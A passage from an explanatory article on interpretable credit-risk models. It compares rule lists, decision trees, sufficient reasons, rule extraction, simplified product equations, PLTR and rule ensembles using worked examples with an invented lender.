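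The rules don't rank applicants within the same region. Rule 3 accepts Ben, and it also accepts an applicant who uses exactly 0.80 of the limit, has missed one payment and is on the first day of a job. Under the equation, Ben's probability of default is 0.04 and the other applicant's is 0.57. The lender could attach a default rate to each rule, but three rules give only three levels of risk, so the lender could tighten its lending only in large steps.

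Rules also don't let one input compensate for another, so two missed payments lead to a refusal however strong the rest of the file is.

### Whether the rule that fired is the explanation

Angelino and colleagues consider rule lists interpretable because the rules provide a reason for each prediction, and Letham and colleagues make a similar claim. This holds well for Ana, since rule 2 states two facts about her that led to the refusal, but the rule that accepted Ben, "otherwise, accept", states no facts about him.

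Ben is accepted because neither refusal rule applies to him. Rule 1 does not apply because he has missed fewer than two payments. Rule 2 does not apply to anyone who uses at most 0.80 of the limit or has at least three years in the job, and both are true of Ben. A rule with two conditions does not apply if either is unmet, so the number of possible explanations multiplies as the list grows. With ten such rules above the default, there could be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of unmet conditions, taking one from each rule.

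A rule low in the list is also easy to misread. Letham and colleagues derived a list for stroke risk from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat. Its sixth rule gives patients aged 70 or under a risk of 4.6%. Someone reading that rule alone might apply it to every patient of that age, but it covers only those who match none of the first five rules. A 65-year-old with a past cerebrovascular disorder matches an earlier rule, which gives a risk of at least 47.8%.

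*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* proposes measuring this hidden length by the average number of conditions behind each decision across the training cases. In a list, the count for each decision includes the conditions of all earlier rules as well as those of the rule that fired. Suppose 10% of the invented lender's applicants have two or more missed payments, 70% have at most one and use up to 0.80 of the limit, and the other 20% have at most one and use more than 0.80. The list then averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 conditions, and the tree averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.1. In the paper's tests on ten datasets, a method that produces lists had the fewest rules on many of them but averaged more conditions per decision than the other methods.

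The measure overstates the reader's work, though. It counts the condition in rule 1 towards the explanation of Ana's refusal, but the lender would have refused her even if that rule had applied.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason shows more exactly what a decision depends on. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of the applicant's input values that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any of its values would make a different decision possible.

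Under the rule list, Ana's credit use of 0.90 and her two years in the job are together a sufficient reason for her refusal. With those two values fixed, the lender refuses her whether she has no missed payments or five. Neither value is enough alone, because she could be accepted with more years in the job or lower credit use.

Ben has two minimal sufficient reasons. One is his clean payment record together with his credit use of 0.30, and the other is his clean record together with his ten years in the job. The tree shows only the first because it tests credit use before years in the job. A tree that tested them in the opposite order would give the same decisions but show the second reason.

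The definition also works for the equation, once each input has a range. Suppose credit use runs from 0 to 1, missed payments from 0 to 12 and years in the job from 0 to 40. Ana's log-odds are 1.79 above the cutoff. At their most favourable values, her years in the job could lower the log-odds by 3.8, her credit use by 2.7 and her missed payments by 0.9. If her years in the job and credit use are fixed at their actual values, missed payments can lower the log-odds by only 0.9, which isn't enough to reach the cutoff. If only her years in the job are fixed, the other two inputs can lower the log-odds by 3.6, which is more than enough.

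| Applicant | Sufficient reasons under the rule list | Sufficient reason under the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (refused) | credit use and years in job | credit use and years in job |
| Ben (accepted) | missed payments and credit use; or missed payments and years in job | missed payments and credit use |

Ben's clean record and long tenure don't guarantee acceptance under the equation, because using his whole limit would bring his log-odds to −1.0, above the cutoff of −1.39. Which facts are sufficient under the equation also depends on the assumed ranges. If nobody could have more than 19 years in a job, Ana's credit use and missed payment together would be a second sufficient reason for her refusal.

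### Conditions that a path doesn't need

Ana's path through the tree begins with "none or one missed payment". Read literally, this suggests that the lender refused her partly because she had missed so few payments. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows how to remove such conditions. The procedure drops each condition in turn and checks whether a path to the opposite decision becomes possible. The condition on missed payments can be removed because both acceptance paths still conflict with Ana's credit use or tenure. Dropping either of the other conditions would make an acceptance path possible, so both stay.

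For some policies, every decision tree has paths with unnecessary conditions. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Any tree for this policy has to check the signs one after another, so an applicant with only the last sign gets a path of ten conditions, even though that sign alone is enough for a refusal.

Izza and colleagues also found unneeded conditions in trees that a commercial tool, designed to produce interpretable trees, had learned from data. On a lending dataset, the tree had 23 paths, and 73% of them contained at least one unneeded input. Those paths covered 80% of all possible combinations of inputs, and on average a quarter of the inputs on them were unneeded. On the German credit data, 38% of the tree's 13 paths had unneeded inputs, and those paths covered 10% of possible combinations. Published examples of trees from algorithms that search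 for the best small tree also had unneeded conditions, on between 55% and 75% of their paths. Removing the unneeded conditions from the commercial tool's trees took at most 0.4 seconds per tree, so lenders have little reason to send applicants the raw path.

Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, work out when the rule that fired can serve as the explanation. In a rule set, the conditions of that rule are a sufficient reason for the decision if no rule with a different decision can apply to the same case. They are a minimal sufficient reason if the rules also contain no redundant conditions. The invented rule set meets both requirements for refusals, but its acceptances come from the default, which has no conditions to read.

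Siala and colleagues then checked whether common software meets these requirements. In rule sets learned with Orange, a data-mining package, about half of the pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same case. With Boomer, which deliberately combines many rules to improve accuracy, the figure was 99%. Trees have no such conflicts, but all 175 scikit-learn classification trees for which the analysis finished contained redundant conditions. On average, a third of the conditions were redundant, because the cases they excluded reached the same decision by other paths. The commercial tool searches for optimal trees, and among its trees with redundant conditions, the average was 10%.

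### How hard it is to find a reason

Barceló and colleagues compare models by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single decision. They prove their results for yes/no inputs. In the table, "easy" means computation time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method can guarantee this unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

| Question | Tree | Linear model |
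|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy |
| Is a given set of values a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Easy |
| If only some inputs are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance? | Easy | Hard |

For a linear model, ranking the inputs gives the smallest sufficient reason, as in Ana's calculation. In a tree, the importance of one input depends on the others, so no such ranking exists. Izza and colleagues' procedure quickly finds a minimal reason, one that needs all its conditions, but another minimal reason might have fewer.

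The tree's advantage in counting probably matters less to a lender. The count treats every combination of the unknown inputs as equally likely, which is not true of real applicants, and Barceló and colleagues show that it can be approximated efficiently for linear models. They find that neither trees nor linear models are clearly easier overall, although neural networks are at least as hard as both on every question. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single decisions to a model's overall logic.

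Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, prove that finding even a minimal sufficient reason is computationally hard for rule lists and rule sets, although it is easy for trees. For a list, it can be hard just to tell whether any applicant could receive a particular decision, because earlier rules may together apply to everyone who meets a later rule's conditions.

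These are worst-case results, and in practice the computation is manageable. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva learned 360 lists from 72 datasets and used a logic solver to find every minimal sufficient reason for every case. The solver finished within the 30-minute limit for each list, even for lists with more than a thousand rules. Most cases had only one minimal reason, but on some datasets the reasons averaged almost 16 conditions. The smallest sets of inputs whose change could reverse a decision were much shorter, averaging at most 2.8 inputs.

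Credit models are often small as well. A scorecard with 15 inputs has only 32,768 subsets of inputs, which a computer can check one by one. The task is difficult mainly for people who work from the printed rules. Ana can find her reason in a list of three rules, but she would struggle with a list of three hundred. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that ease of computation is the right definition of interpretability.

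### Small changes in the data and growing lists

Letham and colleagues describe decision trees as notorious for changing entirely after small changes to the training data. If two questions separate defaulters almost equally well, a handful of borrowers can determine which comes first, and all later questions are then chosen for different groups of borrowers. Many quite different trees may be about equally accurate, so the lender might not notice the change from its performance figures.

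Their own lists seem more stable. They fitted the stroke model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the patients each time. All five lists had seven rules, and the conditions overlapped considerably. This is only modest evidence, because any two training sets shared three quarters of their patients. In simulations with data generated by a rule list, the method came closer to the true list as the number of cases rose from 100 to 5,000, but real borrowers' defaults don't follow a rule list.

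Finding the optimal list doesn't remove the problem, because the optimal list can change with the data. With 10,000 borrowers and λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list if it corrects 105 mistakes but drops out if it corrects only 95. If rule 2 were that close to the threshold, a difference of ten borrowers could determine whether the lender refuses Ana.

The number of rules can also become very large. The lists that Ignatiev and Marques-Silva learned had between 6 and 2,055 rules, and the Orange rule sets that Siala and colleagues examined averaged 175. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) notes that methods that rank candidate rules and then prune them often keep too many to interpret easily. The number can also vary considerably between splits of the data, as it did on German credit and bank marketing data for a method that condenses many trees into one.

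CORELS limits the length of a rule list by adding a penalty, λ, for each rule. At λ = 0.01, an optimal list can't have more than 50 rules, however much data the lender has. At λ = 0.001, the limit is 500. Each rule in an optimal list must also decide at least a share λ of the training cases. At λ = 0.01, an optimal list would therefore leave out a rule that applied to only 0.5% of borrowers, even if it identified the defaulters among them perfectly.

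## Reading rules off a fitted equation

A lender that already has an accurate model can derive rules from it instead of learning them from borrowers' records. Researchers call this rule extraction, and early work applied it to neural networks. In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) tried three extraction methods on three real credit datasets. One of them, Trepan, runs many applicants, some of them artificial, through the network and grows a decision tree that reproduces the network's outputs. Another, Neurorule, groups the activity of the network's internal units into a few levels, then generates rules that link the inputs to these levels and the levels to a decision. Both gave compact rules that predicted well compared with logistic regression and a standard tree learner. Baesens and colleagues also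 arranged the rules as decision tables, in which a credit manager could look up why the model classed an applicant as good or bad.

Later work extracts rules from ensembles, which combine the predictions of many trees. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) describes two kinds of method. The first selects a few representative paths from the trees, since every path is already a rule, and the second learns new rules from the ensemble's predictions. In *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026) used the second kind on XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, trained on 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian firms. Their algorithm starts with 120 candidate rule lists and repeatedly recombines and alters them, favouring lists that reproduce XGBoost's decisions and use its most important inputs. One of the resulting lists predicts default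 for firms at least nine years old whose cash flow is at most 2% of assets, and for firms aged 9 to 40 whose retained earnings are below −8% of assets.

The extracted rules had an average fidelity of 0.856. Fidelity here is the average of the share of XGBoost's default predictions that the rules reproduce and the same share for its non-default predictions. The figure is less impressive when XGBoost flags few firms as likely to default. Suppose it flagged 10% of firms and the rules reproduced 85% of each kind of prediction. The rules would flag 8.5% of firms in agreement with XGBoost and another 13.5% of firms in disagreement, so XGBoost would not have flagged most of the firms that the rules did.

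Whether such rules are good enough depends on their purpose. If a black box accepts an applicant who later defaults, a rule that also accepts her gains fidelity to the black box but loses accuracy. According to Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020), the computer scientist Zhou concluded in 2004 that rules should be chosen for accuracy if they will replace the black box and for fidelity if they will be used to understand it. In the second case, a lender should even worry if the rules predict better than the model, because they may then hide its weaknesses. This applies to a lender that sends out extracted rules as the reasons for a model's refusals. Yet according to *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), work on tree ensembles usually compares methods by predictive performance and neglects fidelity.

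### Five forms of one equation

Lumadjeng and colleagues measure both. They begin with a model that is already transparent, their product of inputs raised to fitted powers, and rewrite it in four simpler forms. The full equation is

z = α × x₁^β₁ × x₂^β₂ × … × xₘ^βₘ

The exponents can be negative or fractional, which requires positive inputs, so the method first rescales every input to between 0.01 and 10.01. The method comes from an earlier paper, *ECSEL* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026), which also allows several such products to be added together. Training minimises the log-loss plus a penalty on the size of the exponents.

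As in logistic regression, z is the log-odds of default, but the inputs multiply it instead of adding to it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln |z| = ln |α| + β₁ ln x₁ + β₂ ln x₂ + … + βₘ ln xₘ

If an input rises by 1%, z changes by about β%. Doubling an input with an exponent of 1.4 multiplies z by 2^1.4 = 2.64 for every applicant. These percentages refer to the rescaled input, though, and the logarithm gives changes near the bottom of each range a very large effect. Moving from the minimum to a tenth of the way up the range changes ln x by 4.6, while moving through the remaining nine tenths changes it by 2.3.

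The first simplification is the pruned equation. It keeps the inputs with the largest exponents, sets the other exponents to zero, and leaves the surviving ones unchanged. Lumadjeng and colleagues choose the smallest number of inputs whose PR-AUC on validation data stays within 0.01 of the full equation's. They also prove a limit on the damage:

change in ln |z| ≤ 4.61 × (sum of the absolute values of the dropped exponents)

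The 4.61 is the largest absolute value that ln x can take on the rescaled range. If the dropped exponents sum to 0.5, ln |z| can change by up to 2.3, a tenfold change in z. The limit is a reason to drop the smallest exponents first, but it doesn't guarantee that the ranking stays the same.

The directional rule keeps the inputs of the pruned equation and replaces each exponent with its sign:

directional score = sum of ln x over inputs that raise risk − sum of ln x over inputs that lower it

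The scorecard replaces each value with a yes/no condition, such as "credit use is high", where "high" means at or above the median in the training data. Each condition then earns whole points in proportion to its exponent:

points = the larger of 1 and round(5 × |β| / largest |β|)

The tally gives every condition one point. For both forms, the lender flags anyone whose total reaches a cutoff chosen on validation data.

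| Form | Inputs | Values | Direction of each effect | Strength of each effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | all | continuous | kept | exact |
| Pruned equation | some | continuous | kept | exact |
| Directional rule | some | continuous | kept | dropped |
| Scorecard | some | yes or no | kept | rounded to whole points |
| Tally | some | yes or no | kept | dropped |

Their worked example has three inputs left after pruning, and c is a positive constant:

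z = c × (credit use)^1.4 × (months employed)^−0.9 × (age)^−0.4

The risk conditions are therefore high credit use, few months employed and low age, and the exponents convert to 5, 3 and 1 points. In this example, the cutoff is two conditions for the tally and 6 points for the scorecard. Both flag an applicant with high credit use and few months employed but not a low age, who meets two conditions and scores 8 points. Only the tally flags an applicant with few months employed, a low age and moderate credit use, who also meets two conditions but scores 4 points.

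The directional rule divides credit use by the product of the other two inputs and then takes a logarithm, which can be left out because it doesn't affect the ranking. The three applicants in the table below and their rescaled values are invented.

| Applicant | Credit use | Months employed | Age | Equation (z / c) | Directional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
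| C | 3 | 0.1 | 6 | 18.1 | 5.00 |

The equation assigns A a higher risk than B, mostly because of A's credit use. The directional rule gives credit use no extra weight and ranks B as riskier.

### What the simplifications cost

Lumadjeng and colleagues tested the forms on four public datasets: 395,492 loans from the Lending Club platform, 30,000 credit card accounts, 151,112 online purchases and 284,807 card transactions. They split each dataset at random into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, and repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives averages over the five runs, with fidelity measured as Kendall's tau-b against the full equation.

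| Dataset (chance PR-AUC) | Measure | Full | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (0.101) | PR-AUC | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| | Fidelity | 1 | 0.846 | 0.568 | 0.206 | 0.196 |
| Credit card default (0.221) | PR-AUC | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
| | Fidelity | 1 | 0.820 | 0.744 | 0.375 | 0.530 |
| Online purchase fraud (0.094) | PR-AUC | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
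| | Fidelity | 1 | 0.845 | 0.831 | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Card fraud (0.002) | PR-AUC | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| | Fidelity | 1 | 0.698 | 0.614 | 0.259 | 0.406 |

Pruning barely reduces accuracy. On the loan data, it removes about 36 of the 42 inputs for a loss of 0.001. As a check, Lumadjeng and colleagues also trained equations that keep only a fixed number of the largest exponents after every training step. These kept the same inputs as the pruned equations on three datasets and largely the same ones on credit card default, and had a slightly higher PR-AUC on all four. This agreement is reassuring, but both methods select by the size of the exponent on the same rescaled inputs, so they would tend to share any bias from the rescaling.

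Even pruning changes the ranking noticeably. Ignoring ties, a tau-b of 0.846 means that the two equations order about 8% of pairs in opposite ways. The gap between accuracy and fidelity is clearest for the directional rule on credit card default. It predicts as well as the full equation (0.381 against 0.380), but its tau-b of 0.744 means that it reverses roughly one pair in eight. A lender could reasonably replace the equation with this rule. But if it made decisions with the equation and explained them with the rule, it would sometimes tell a refused applicant that she was riskier than an accepted one when the rule ranks them the other way round.

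Turning values into yes/no conditions reduces accuracy far more than dropping the exponents' sizes. Lumadjeng and colleagues conclude that, on these datasets, the continuous values carry more predictive information than the exact exponents. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a rule to use by hand, because the scorecard and the tally, which need only simple addition, lose the most accuracy.

On credit card default, the scorecard does worse than the tally on both measures, although in principle it should do better, since it keeps some information about each input's strength. The scorecard probably does worse because its points come from exponents fitted to continuous values during training. An input can have a large exponent because its extreme values are informative, but be of little use when the card records only whether it is above the median.

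The comparison does not include ordinary logistic regression. *ECSEL* includes it on two of the same data sources, though ECSEL's equation could have up to three products there. On credit card default, the paper reports that ECSEL identified 34% of defaulters and logistic regression 25%. On the loan data, the figures were 93% and 70%. Some of the gap may come from the tuning, which could adjust the decision cutoff for ECSEL but not for logistic regression.

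### Predicting how much the ranking will change

Lumadjeng and colleagues also derive a formula that predicts the directional rule's fidelity from the fitted exponents and the training data. Let β be the list of exponents, d the list of their signs (with 0 for each dropped input), and Σ the covariance matrix of the logarithms of the inputs, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. The correlation between the two log-scores is

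ρ = βᵀΣd / (√(βᵀΣβ) × √(dᵀΣd))

and the predicted rank agreement is

τ = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

If no inputs have been dropped, the inputs are uncorrelated, and their logarithms have equal variance, the first formula reduces to the sum of the absolute exponents divided by √(number of inputs × sum of squared exponents). Exponents of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4 give 2.7 / √(3 × 2.93) = 0.91, and a τ of about 0.73. If the three exponents were equal, both figures would be 1, because the directional rule would discard nothing. Fidelity falls as a few exponents become much larger than the rest, or when correlations between the inputs amplify the differences.

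The formula's predictions of fidelity were close on the two credit datasets and the card-fraud data. Across 15 fitted equations, the average error was 0.017 and the largest was 0.039, while the observed fidelities ranged from 0.25 to 0.83. The formula is a good explanation of when dropping the sizes of the exponents matters, but it saves little work because a lender with the training data could compute both scores and compare the rankings.

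The average error on the online fraud data was 0.236. The first formula always holds, but the second assumes that the logarithms of the inputs follow an elliptical distribution, such as the multivariate normal, in which ties practically never occur. The main inputs in the fraud equation count how many purchases share an IP address or a device. Many purchases have the same low counts and so receive the same score. Whether two nearly equal scores are exactly equal affects tau-b but hardly changes the correlation.

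Suppose the directional rule gives 90% of purchases the same score, while the full equation separates them by tiny amounts, and the two agree about every other pair. Then both order only 19% of pairs, and tau-b is 0.19 / √(0.19 × 1) = 0.44, however high the correlation. One of the five fraud equations had a correlation of 0.973 and a tau-b of 0.440. Ties can also make the formula's prediction of tau-b from the correlation too low. Three other equations had correlations of about 0.96, for which it predicts 0.82, but their tau-b was about 0.98. The reported averages imply that the fifth had a correlation of only about 0.68.

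### What the displayed rules require

On the loan data, the directional rule that Lumadjeng and colleagues display describes seven inputs as "high" or "low". It predicts default for borrowers who have paid a lot of interest but little in total, whose last payment was long ago, and so on. The rule is a ranking score, although it reads like a rule in a rule list, where every condition must hold. Applicant C in the table above has neither high credit use nor a low age, but ranks first because a very low number of months employed outweighs the other inputs. The displayed rule gives no cutoff for each "high" and "low" or for the total, so nobody could use it alone to work out whether a given borrower would be flagged. Readers in the paper's small survey still found it easier to understand than the pruned equation. Lumadjeng and colleagues say they evaluate each form as the classifier it displays,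 which is true of the scorecard and the tally but not quite of this rule.

The equation's raw probabilities also all fall on the same side of 50%, because a product of positive inputs is always positive and z therefore has the same sign as α for everyone. The displayed loan equation has an α of 5.91, so it gives every borrower a default probability above 50%, although only 10.1% defaulted. Each borrower who repaid adds at least −ln 0.5 = 0.69 to the log-loss. The average over all borrowers is therefore at least 0.62, whereas predicting 10.1% for everyone would give 0.33.

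The ranking can still be good, but the decision cutoff has to be set at an unusual value. *ECSEL* gives an equation with a positive α and a cutoff of 0.559 for predicting whether visitors to a shopping site will buy. A visitor with a "probability" of 0.555 therefore counts as unlikely to buy. The paper also reports a probability of 0.450 for another visitor, which the printed equation can't produce, so the equation is presumably not the whole model.

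Lumadjeng and colleagues recalibrate the probabilities by using the validation data to fit a step function that converts scores into observed default rates and never falls as the score rises. Afterwards, the average gap between predicted and observed rates was at most 0.016 for every form. A small gap does not show that a form can tell cases apart, because a model that gives everyone the average rate is also well calibrated. The card-fraud scorecard, for example, has a gap of 0.000 but finds hardly any fraud. A reader who wants a probability also needs the step function, which none of the displayed forms includes.

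#### Inputs that do not exist at application

Six of the seven inputs in the displayed loan rule exist only after the lender has paid out the loan: interest received, total payment, the last payment, outstanding principal, the time since the last payment, and the time since the loan began. *Credit risk prediction in an imbalanced social lending environment* (2018), which also uses Lending Club data, removed the first four as leaks, meaning inputs that give away the outcome. A long time since the last payment is also partly a record of the default, because a borrower who defaults stops paying. The seventh input is income, and a high income counts towards a prediction of default.

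Inputs recorded after a loan is made can make a model look far better than any lender could achieve. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on loans from another platform, Bondora, in *PaMIR*, a benchmark of public credit data. A model that used 30 such columns reached an AUC of 1.000, while one that used only columns available at application reached 0.768. A check that rejects any single column with an AUC above 0.95 would have caught just one of the post-loan columns, because most reveal the outcome only in combination.

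The PR-AUC of 0.886 on the loan data is therefore weak evidence of how well the equation would select applicants. The leaks probably also exaggerate the loss from simplification. Early instalments on a loan consist largely of interest, so a borrower who stopped paying early has paid a lot of interest relative to the total. The two largest exponents in the displayed equation, 1.92 for interest received and −1.77 for total payment, give almost exactly this ratio, which cannot be captured by checking separately whether each amount is above its median. The credit card default data are the better guide for lenders, and the loss from the full equation to the tally there is 0.046, compared with 0.586 on the loan data.

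#### Cutpoints at the median

Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed every cutpoint at the median to isolate the effect of turning values into yes/no conditions. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that a median split doesn't introduce bias, but that a continuous variable loses the most information when it is reduced to two categories.

A median split is almost certain to fail for rare events. The pruned card-fraud equation keeps three inputs. If the three conditions were independent, one transaction in eight would meet all of them. Even if that eighth contained every fraud, only 1.4% of its transactions would be fraudulent, which is close to the scorecard's PR-AUC of 0.018. Lumadjeng and colleagues attribute the poor result to the dataset's anonymised inputs, but the choice of cutpoint seems enough to explain most of it.

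These results show what happens when someone converts a fitted equation into points without refitting. They don't show that scorecards in general are inaccurate, because conventional scorecards use several ranges per input and fit their weights after binning.

#### A negligible input that becomes decisive

The displayed equation for online purchase fraud has four inputs. Their exponents are 0.56 for the number of purchases that share an IP address, 0.27 for the number that share a device, 0.01 for a yes/no indicator of the customer's sex, and −0.01 for the purchase value. Rescaling sets the sex indicator to 0.01 or 10.01, a ratio of 1,001, so it changes z by a factor of 1,001^0.01 = 1.07, and two customers who differ only in sex get almost the same score.

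The tally flags a purchase only if all four conditions hold. The sex indicator is now necessary, so the tally never flags customers of one sex, however many purchases share their device and IP address. In the scorecard, the indicator's exponent would round to zero points, but the formula gives every input at least one. The conditions are worth 5, 2, 1 and 1 points, and the cutoff is 8. When both counts are high, the scorecard flags customers of one sex whatever the purchase value, but flags those of the other sex only if the value is low.

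The directional rule magnifies the effect of sex even more. It raises the exponent from 0.01 to 1, so sex multiplies the score by 1,001, as much as moving the IP count from the bottom of its range to the top. This may have lowered the correlation to 0.68 in one of the five fraud equations. The directional rule's averages on this dataset, a PR-AUC of 0.639 and a tau-b of 0.831, do not reveal this, so a validator would have to compare each input's effect before and after the simplification.

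## Models that combine rules with coefficients

Lumadjeng and colleagues fitted their equation first and then turned it into rules. A lender can also write the rules first and use logistic regression to weight them. Each rule becomes an input that equals 1 for applicants who meet its conditions and 0 for everyone else, and the regression gives it a coefficient.

### Adding a rule to the invented lender's equation

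Rule 2 in the invented lender's list covers applicants who use more than 0.80 of their limit and have been in the job for under three years. Suppose the lender adds this rule to its regression and fits all the coefficients again:

log-odds of default = −2.9 + 2.5 × (share of credit limit used) + 0.9 × (missed payments last year) − 0.08 × (years in job) + 0.8 × (1 if rule 2 applies, otherwise 0)

Meeting the rule multiplies the odds of default by e^0.8 = 2.23, on top of what credit use and tenure already contribute. Ana's log-odds are now −2.9 + 2.25 + 0.9 − 0.16 + 0.8 = 0.89, which gives a default probability of 0.71. Ben doesn't meet the rule, and his probability is 0.05.

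A coefficient usually shows the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, but the 0.8 doesn't work this way, because Ana can't stop meeting the rule unless her credit use or her time in the job changes. After another year in the job, she would lose the 0.8 for the rule and 0.08 for the year, which would lower her probability to 0.50. The rule list would then accept her, but this equation would still refuse her. She would have to cut her credit use to just under 0.31 instead.

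Everyone who meets the rule would be above the cutoff even without the added 0.8, so it doesn't change their decisions. This includes the safest of them, who have missed no payments, use barely more than 0.80 of the limit and have been in the job for almost three years. Adding the rule changes decisions only for people who don't meet it. An applicant who uses 0.85 of the limit, has missed no payments and has eight years in the job had a probability of 0.22 under the original equation. The new probability is just under 0.20, so the lender accepts. It fell because the original coefficient on credit use averaged a steep effect among new employees with a milder one among everyone else, and the rule now accounts for part of the steep effect.

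Weights become harder to read when rules overlap. Suppose the lender uses two rules about high credit use. It can write them in several ways that give identical predictions:

| Rules in the equation | Coefficients | Total for a new employee with high use | Total for a longer-serving one |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 0.80; over 0.80 and under 3 years | 0.3; 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| over 0.80; over 0.80 and 3 years or more | 0.8; −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
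| over 0.80 and under 3 years; over 0.80 and 3 years or more | 0.8; 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

In the middle version, high credit use combined with a long tenure seems to lower risk, although it adds 0.3 overall. A reader can interpret each weight separately only in the last version, where nobody meets both rules.

### Penalised logistic tree regression

Penalised logistic tree regression (PLTR) finds the rules automatically. Dumitrescu and colleagues proposed it in a working paper, *Machine Learning or Econometrics for Credit Scoring*, and published the journal version in 2022. They wanted to keep the interpretability of logistic regression but match the higher accuracy of random forests, which average the predictions of many trees.

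PLTR begins by growing very short trees. It grows one tree with a single split for each input, and one with two splits for each pair of inputs. Ten inputs give 10 single trees and 45 pair trees, and twenty inputs give 20 and 190. Each tree supplies a rule of one or two conditions, and the rules become the yes/no inputs of a logistic regression. Training then minimises

log-loss + λ × sum of (w × |coefficient|)

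The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and w varies from rule to rule. A rule's coefficient stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the log-loss by more than λ × w per unit, so most rules drop out. PLTR uses a version called the adaptive lasso, in which w is larger for rules that looked weak in a preliminary fit. The penalty therefore removes those rules more readily and shrinks the strong ones less.

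For the invented lender, the surviving equation might be

log-odds of default = −2.6 + 1.1 × (over 0.70 of limit) + 1.2 × (at least one missed payment) + 0.6 × (over 0.80 of limit and under 3 years in job)

Ana meets all three rules and gets 0.3, a probability of 0.57. Ben meets none and gets 0.07. Anyone can do this sum by hand because it involves no multiplication. But the equation gives only six different probabilities, so it ranks applicants much more coarsely than the original. A real PLTR model would need more rules, and the number depends on λ and the data.

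In 2022, Dumitrescu and colleagues reported that PLTR predicted default significantly better than ordinary logistic regression on simulated data and four real credit datasets, and was competitive with random forests. A lender that already uses a binned scorecard would probably gain less, because binning also captures thresholds in single inputs and the scorecard lacks only PLTR's pair rules.

Those pair rules also overlap. With ten inputs, each input can appear in its own tree and in nine pair trees, often with slightly different thresholds. In the equation above, the 0.6 understates how much Ana's high credit use counts against her, because she also meets the rule worth 1.1. If two rules cover nearly the same borrowers, the penalty tends to drop one of them, and a slightly different sample could change which one. A validator therefore has to consider all the rules that use an input together.

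### Rule ensembles and smooth curves

Rule ensembles usually use larger trees and many more of them. Every branch, including those partway down a tree, can supply a rule. A tree with four end groups has six branches, so 100 such trees give up to 600 candidate rules. The model adds the rules to ordinary linear terms, and a penalty again removes most of them.

Rules are a clumsy way to describe gradual effects. If risk falls steadily with income, a tree can only approximate the slope with a staircase, which takes a separate rule for each step. Spline-rule ensembles therefore also include splines, smooth curves that join several polynomial pieces:

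log-odds of default = intercept + linear terms + curves + weighted rules

De Lange, de Bock and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Quest for Interpretability and Performance in Credit Scoring*, tested three versions of the spline-rule ensemble on credit data. One took its rules from boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. The other two used random forests and bagging, which grow trees independently on resampled data. The ensembles outperformed traditional interpretable classifiers and competed well with state-of-the-art models, and rules from boosting generally worked best. According to the conference abstract of the same title, the ensembles did particularly well on datasets with a high share of numeric inputs, which makes sense because a curve adds nothing to a yes/no input.

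A reader can still check by hand which rules apply to an applicant, but needs a graph or a lookup table for each curve. The effect of one input may also be spread over a linear term, a curve and several rules, some nested inside others, so no single weight describes it. De Lange and colleagues present a case study in which their model is easier to interpret than a tree ensemble, but it would be harder to show the same advantage over a short scorecard.

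### Probabilistic rule models

In *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), who work at the New York firm Stratyfy, build weighted rules from Markov logic. Markov logic attaches a weight to each logical statement, so a case can violate a statement but is penalized for it. A typical credit model of this kind has 10 to 30 rules with one or two conditions each. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, the borrower defaults" and a weight ψ between 0 and 1.

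The model compares two possible outcomes for an applicant, default and repayment. When the conditions of a rule hold, default agrees with the rule and contributes a factor of ψ, while repayment breaks it and contributes 1 − ψ. When the conditions don't hold, neither outcome can break the rule. Both then get the same factor, which cancels. A base rule with no conditions, of weight ψ₀, sets the general level of risk. The odds are therefore

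odds of default = ψ₀ / (1 − ψ₀) × product of ψ / (1 − ψ) over the rules that apply

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for rules of this form the model is a logistic regression whose inputs are all rules. Each coefficient is ln(ψ / (1 − ψ)). A weight of 0.5 has no effect, and a weight of 0.69 corresponds to the coefficient of 0.8 on rule 2 above. Lesnik and Schäfer convert weights into points in much the same way as a scorecard does:

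points = −a × ln(ψ / (1 − ψ))

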